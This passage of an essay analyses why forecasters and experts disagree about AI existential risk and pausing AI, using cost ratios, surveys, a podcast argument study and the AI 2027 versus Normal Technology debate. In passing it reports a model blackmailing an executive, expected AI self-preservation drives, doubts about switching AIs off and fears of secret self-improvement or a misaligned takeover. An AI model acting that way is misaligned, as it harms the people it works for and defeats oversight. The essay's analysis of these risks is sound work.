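In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to nearly everything in Bostrom's argument apart from the arithmetic. He cares about future generations, which Bostrom left out. He also thinks most people would not trade their survival for life extension in the way Bostrom's models require. He predicts that if people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would not name even 1% and would think the question was mad. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

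The rule does not cover the objection about consent. The other two objections would change the ratio, one by adding future people to the harm of a catastrophe and the other by reducing the value of a very long life.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom distance himself from conclusions that policymakers may still adopt. Both points can be fair, since readers may quote a careful author's calculation without its caveats.

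*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that even risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which he thought worrying. They gain from a successful launch only if they live to see it, whereas future generations would still benefit from a later one.

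### Present people and future generations

Bostrom once gave the best-known argument on the other side. Haggstrom quotes his 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, an existential catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing 10 million billion lives, because it would prevent so many future people from existing.

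With that figure as the denominator, Nora's pause would be justified at any probability of danger above about one in 160 million, and Omar's at any above one in 16 million. The millions of lives lost to a needless pause barely affect whether it is justified. That depends on whether the pause lowers the risk at all. If it raised the risk slightly, the same number would be a reason to oppose it. So two people who both put future generations first can still disagree sharply about pausing, and their dispute will be almost entirely about facts.

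In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports faster AI mainly because he expects it to bring billions of people now alive better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. When asked why he doesn't consider the next few billion years, he replies that people almost never ask this outside debates about AI. A hospital, for example, can open a new ward without showing how it will affect the distant future.

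Defenders of future generations can answer that decisions on a hospital ward cannot end humanity and that AI might. The disagreement is partly about whether the usual ways of weighing harms against forgone benefits apply to AI.

### Lives, income and the worst outcomes

People who value life equally may still differ greatly in how much risk they would accept for more income. Jones points out that an extra dollar does far more for poor people, so they may reasonably take risks that the rich would refuse. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old, the sick and the unhappy, who have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a slower approach. He thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice require, should move faster on AI.

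But giving extra weight to the worst off can also favour delay. On one view Bostrom discusses, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The young then have the most to lose, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. They valued time more than their relatives and others who spoke for them had guessed.

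That study is evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone's death to do so, which is the trade at issue.

People also disagree about whether human extinction is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over time. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and might accept less risk of extinction. If someone thinks extinction is ten times as bad as scattered deaths, Jones's limit on acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%.

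A person who makes that adjustment should explain why. If the reason is that extinction prevents future generations from existing, adding those generations to the harm separately would count them twice.

### Where the two camps reach opposite verdicts

The skeptics in the 2023 study ended at a median probability of 0.12% and the concerned camp at 20%, which are odds of about 0.0012 and 0.25. Suppose a person at each median accepts the same cost ratio, meaning the benefits lost by acting needlessly divided by the harm avoided by acting when the danger is real. If that ratio is between 0.0012 and 0.25, the concerned person would act and the skeptic would not. Below that range both would act, and above it neither would.

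The table applies this to the ratios worked out so far.

| Assumptions | Action | Cost ratio | Skeptic at 0.12% | Concerned at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's, with Bostrom's 2013 value for the future | One-year pause | 0.000000006 | Act | Act |
| Nora's | One-year pause | 0.0078 | Don't act | Act |
| Jones, γ of 3, 10% growth | Give up AI | 0.019 | Don't act | Act |
| Jones, γ of 2, 10% growth | Give up AI | 0.052 | Don't act | Act |
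| Omar's | One-year pause | 0.078 | Don't act | Act |
| Bostrom 2026, risk falls by a tenth | One-year delay | 0.25 | Don't act | About even |
| Jones, γ of 2, death rate halved | Give up AI | 0.41 | Don't act | Don't act |
| Bostrom 2026, lives of 1,400 years | Give up superintelligence | 34 | Don't act | Don't act |

The forecasts are 2.3 bans apart, while the cost ratios in the table span nearly ten bans, or 3.6 without the first row. Disagreement about costs is therefore large enough to decide the verdict for either camp, though nobody knows which ratios the 22 forecasters would have chosen.

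Some people would be hard to persuade. Claire, the skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001%, would reject a pause even under the assumptions in the first row.

The comparison is approximate because the study counted a collapse that some people survive as a catastrophe, while Jones and Bostrom assume that everyone dies. The forecasts also allow for whatever precautions people take before 2100, while the risk in the models is that of going ahead.

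### Skeptics who think 1% is too high

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many skeptics found their forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third objected to being called a skeptic, arguing that someone can give AI a small chance of causing extinction and still be concerned about it.

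The most informative remark about costs came from a skeptic who called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high." It implies a cost ratio below 1/99 for whatever policy this person had in mind. The two camps' median probabilities of AI killing that many people were 1% and 32%, which are 1.7 bans apart. If everyone shared this skeptic's cost ratio, the median members of both camps would still support that policy.

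But the skeptic didn't say which policy. Killing 60% of humanity means about 4.8 billion deaths. If a policy would prevent a tenth of that harm, a ratio below 1/99 means that using it needlessly must do less harm than 4.8 million deaths would. Compulsory safety tests might well meet that condition. Nora's one-year pause, at 6.2 million, does slightly too much harm, so this skeptic could consistently support compulsory tests and oppose a pause.

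The remarks come from only a few people, and a person can call a risk high without wanting to do anything expensive about it. But the remarks show that a low estimate of the risk is a poor guide to how much someone wants to do about AI.

### Asking people what risk they would accept

It would be better to ask people directly for their cost ratios, but surveys that do so are hard to find, and the 2023 study didn't include the question. The value of life that Jones uses comes from choices people made about small risks to themselves, such as taking a more dangerous job for higher pay. People don't make such choices about human extinction, so applying the figure to AI is a large extrapolation.

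Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, came closer. They asked Americans whether they supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, and they examined how people's attitudes to AI were related. Having both answers from the same person is useful, but it only sets a limit on that person's cost ratio. Someone who expects a 5% chance of extinction and supports a pause must have a cost ratio below about 0.053, which could mean they think that a pause would sacrifice little, that it would work, or that extinction is immeasurably bad.

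Three numbers would separate these possibilities much better: the chance of catastrophe without a pause, the chance with one, and the highest chance at which the person would still let development continue. Suppose someone answers 4%, 3% and 2%. The first two answers mean they expect a pause to prevent a quarter of the harm. The third gives a cost ratio of about 0.02. Together, the answers imply that they consider a catastrophe about 196 times as bad as a needless pause.

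If another person gave the same first and third answers but expected a pause to lower the chance only to 3.9%, their answers would imply that a catastrophe is about 1,960 times as bad as the delay. That person cares ten times as much about catastrophe relative to delay, yet would call for a pause at the same level of risk. Haggstrom may be right that many people would refuse to name a level. A survey could count the refusals, which would be useful evidence of how far ordinary people accept this way of deciding.

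## What public debates, surveys and joint statements show

Most people who argue about AI in public give reasons for their views but never state a probability or a cost ratio. Sorting those reasons by type gives a rough picture of disagreements in a much larger group than the 22 forecasters. Koçak and colleagues did this with interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests, many of them AI researchers and executives, often talk for two or three hours. The study first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

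### How language models sorted the arguments

The interviews include almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and their premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced the final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

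The models gave each premise one of five labels. A factual premise describes the present or the past, a forecast describes the future, and a causal premise links a cause to an effect. An evaluative premise is a judgment that something is good or bad, and a definitional premise defines what a word covers. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had left unstated.

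Next, they paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest. If one person couldn't hold both conclusions, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root if it didn't depend on any other clash.

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes, four of which came from disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two sources of disagreement were whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's adaptation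 to past technologies is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

### Where the arguments part ways

The table gives each premise type's share of the root clashes, with its share of all premises in brackets. The two numbers would match if guests disagreed about every type equally often.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
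| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative and definitional | 15.2% (22.1%) | 6.9% (18.3%) | 40.1% (29.7%) |

On existential risk, guests clash over forecasts more than twice as often as expected from the share of forecasts among their premises, and over facts about half as often as expected. Values also divide the two sides less than expected, since evaluative premises alone make up 16.6% of the premises but 11.1% of the roots of disagreement.

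In the jobs debate, nearly half the roots are forecasts, mostly about whether new jobs will replace old ones as they have before. Values matter even less there than on existential risk. Values and definitions matter more in the debate about AI companionship, where guests disagree about whether a relationship with a machine can count as a real one. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this but thought human contact was preferable. This debate is small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference could be chance.

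In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) may already exist. Kaplan still thinks extinction from AI deserves about as much worry as aliens landing tomorrow. He could agree with a very worried person about what today's systems can do and still disagree about what they will lead to.

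### Turning premises into priors, evidence and costs

Causal claims are the largest group of roots, and a causal claim can belong to the priors, the evidence or the costs. Reading forecasts as priors, facts as evidence and values as costs would suggest that the existential-risk debate has little to do with costs, but that reading leaves out the causal claims.

LeCun's claim that good AIs can be used against rogue ones lowers the prior probability of a catastrophe. The claim that a model blackmailed an executive because it was completing an obvious story lowers the likelihood ratio for that incident. The claim that a pause would hand the lead to a careless competitor raises the cost ratio. The models would label all three claims "causal".

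Values would account for 11.1% of the roots in the existential-risk debate if none of the causal roots were about costs, and 51.2% if all of them were, even without counting forecasts about how rivals would respond to a pause. The real figure is probably much closer to the bottom of that range. Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by mechanism. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Ten speakers on the other side saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Both arguments are about how likely the catastrophe is.

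That still doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from starting probabilities and how much from evidence. Podcast guests give the conclusions they have reached after years of reading, and nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy what he thought before a particular finding.

### Did the podcasts leave room for costs?

People often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could miss those values. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data are unstated. They add that the 2023 forecasting study, where unstated values had months to emerge, also found that moral conflict wasn't driving the dispute.

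Neither reply fully answers the worry. The models filled in only the premises a conclusion needed, and most conclusions about existential risk concern its size. Someone arguing that the danger is overstated doesn't need a premise about how bad a pause would be. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, as nearly everyone does, but that doesn't show what either would give up to avoid a 1% chance of it. The 2023 study didn't collect cost ratios either, so it can't fill this gap.

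One pair from the jobs debate suggests that values may matter more when people disagree about what to do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought AI's effect on jobs was no cause for concern. The investor Ray Dalio thought automation should be treated as an emergency that needs a serious plan. Of their four root disagreements, two were about cause and effect and two were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent policy. One pair is weak evidence, but a study of arguments about whether to pause AI might well find more disagreement over values than this study did.

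The labels also need some caution. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of premises from 30 guest summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they were checking how the models extracted arguments. The figures in the table also depend on how the models compared and labelled the clashes. For example, the models labelled one of LeCun and Yampolskiy's roots "factual". LeCun said that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy said that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Both statements could be true. The two men disagree about whether past technologies are a good reference class for AI, which is a disagreement about priors.

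Finally, a technology podcast attracts people who find these questions worth answering. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, written during the public alarm of autumn 2026, argues that the real objection to claims of AI doom is to their framing, not their probabilities. It complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists defer to the people building the technology. Someone who rejects the question in this way may never state an optimistic conclusion that the models could pair with a pessimistic one.

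### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Another possible explanation is that skeptical experts haven't come across the case for concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on or study AI, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

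The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AIs would have no goals of their own, and that we could always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table shows average ratings for some of the statements.

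| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

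The last statement is the closest to a question about costs, and the three groups barely differ on it. They disagree much more about when AGI will come and whether people could control it. This fits the podcast results, but a pause would mean giving up much more than safety work does, so people who agree that safety work is worthwhile could still disagree about stopping development.

Some respondents were skeptical about the risk but still wanted people to work on it. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

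Field found that many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew less tended to be less concerned. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

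The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, so their concern could explain their familiarity with the concept. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

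Field also tested whether reading would change minds. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. The reading took less than five minutes, so this was a mild test.

The skeptics in the 2023 study had much more exposure to the arguments and could state the concerned camp's main ones, but their forecasts hardly moved. The two studies are compatible if they describe different people. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence hasn't yet weighed that evidence, and might assign it a high likelihood ratio on learning about it. A skeptic who has spent weeks on the arguments has already assigned them a low one. So teaching researchers about AI safety could narrow some of the gap among experts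 in general while leaving the gap between well-informed people unchanged.

Ignorance could also explain concern. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning, and a skeptic could say this is why they worry.

### AI 2027 and Normal Technology

In April 2025, two forecasts about AI appeared within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to arrive over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools.

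That July, some of the people behind both forecasts spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The two sides then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Five of its eleven points are forecasts and six are about how to respond.

Both sides thought AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure general reasoning. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

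Most importantly, both sides expect AI to behave more or less like an ordinary technology until strong AGI exists. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides also think that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result would not be ordinary at all.

They still disagree about whether and when that will happen. Of the *AI 2027* team, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median date for strong AGI of 2030, Eli Lifland 2035 and Thomas Larsen 2033. In April they had given 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI soon. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because an AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

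Since both sides expected high test scores, high scores don't help us decide which side is right. Years without strong AGI would help a little. Suppose someone on the *AI 2027* side gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and someone on the other side gives it 1%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that outcome was 1.65 times as probable on the second view, only about two decibans of evidence. If it has, that outcome was 40 times as probable on the first view. The joint statement therefore barely narrows the long-term gap, and events are unlikely to close it much before the end of the decade unless something dramatic happens.

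The two sides disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI today. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures may measure different things, but they support opposite views of the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say that each side seems to grow more certain as more data comes out. The podcast study found few root disagreements over current facts, but this is an important one.

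### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one can average the two views and expect AI to transform the world at a medium speed. They describe each view as a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another, so mixing parts of the two can produce something inconsistent. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

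The AI Futures Project calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that calculations about what it can't do no longer matter. On this view, the obstacles that slow adoption today are a poor guide to the period afterwards, because a superintelligence could help remove them. Someone who expects a moderate outcome has to explain what would stop the process partway.

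Only one side treats self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor say they barely discussed it because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need for real-world trials. They concede, however, that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, reduces the Normal Technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge and not neglect safety. The view's low forecast of danger is therefore partly a recommendation, and the forecast fails if people ignore it. Someone who expects companies to neglect safety might accept the prediction and still expect a disaster.

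Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow economic change on slow adoption and their case for safety on people being able to control AI, and they accept that someone can coherently believe one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson took roughly this middle position in 2026, agreeing with them about jobs but not about dangers such as cyberattacks, where attackers don't have to wait for a company to reorganise around a new tool.

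### What changed in 2026

The joint statement said that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code, but they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

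This is hard to reconcile with the joint forecast, but it needn't bring Narayanan and Kapoor closer to the other side. They had already argued that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about how slowly technology changes society, not how fast it improves. Results on whether AI can do AI research bear more directly on the *AI 2027* view. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 that argues from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

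### The same action for different reasons

Six of the eleven points concern what to do. Both sides want more research on alignment and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AIs control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They think companies should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, governments should hire people who understand the technology, and everyone should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

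The rule explains how people with such different forecasts can agree on this. Audits and protection for whistleblowers cost little, and both sides think openness would be useful even if strong AGI never arrives. If an action does more good than harm even when the danger isn't real, taking it needlessly causes no net loss, so the cost ratio is zero or below. Any probability of danger is then enough to justify acting.

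People can agree on AI policy while holding opposite beliefs about AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct but rejects their reason for them. oliviahelens argues instead that AI is so unlike other technologies that the West can't risk slowing down its defences while its adversaries speed up.

The agreement doesn't extend to drastic measures. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety doesn't need extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models, which anyone can download. He and Kapoor set out the case in May 2026, calling an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal government procedures. They argue that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades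 of diplomacy and even military force, and that it worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. They prefer to build up society's defences against misuse.

These arguments, like Omar's doubts about a pause, are about the cost ratio, so they could persuade even someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely.

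The AI Futures Project objects mainly to how the other side handles trade-offs. It estimates that the two sides are about 75% allies, and it shares many of their proposals. But when safety conflicts with economic growth, it wants governments to weigh the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has faced. It also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and says real proposals mostly involve rules for companies and agreements between countries.

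The two sides also disagree about whether to use probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a good reference class nor a precise model, so governments shouldn't use them in cost-benefit calculations. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that people who refuse to act on an uncertain danger end up behaving as if they were certain it was safe. It gives the example of early 2020, when some people discounted the new coronavirus because nobody had proved that it would spread elsewhere as it had in China.

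That example is persuasive partly because the pandemic happened, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares came to nothing. But declining to give a probability doesn't avoid the calculation. Someone who rejects a policy that would do one unit of harm if needless and prevent 100 units if the danger were real is acting as if the odds of danger were below 1 in 100. They may have another reason, such as a belief that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the strength of a disputed theory. Narayanan and Kapoor also make that argument, which evidence about AI can't refute.
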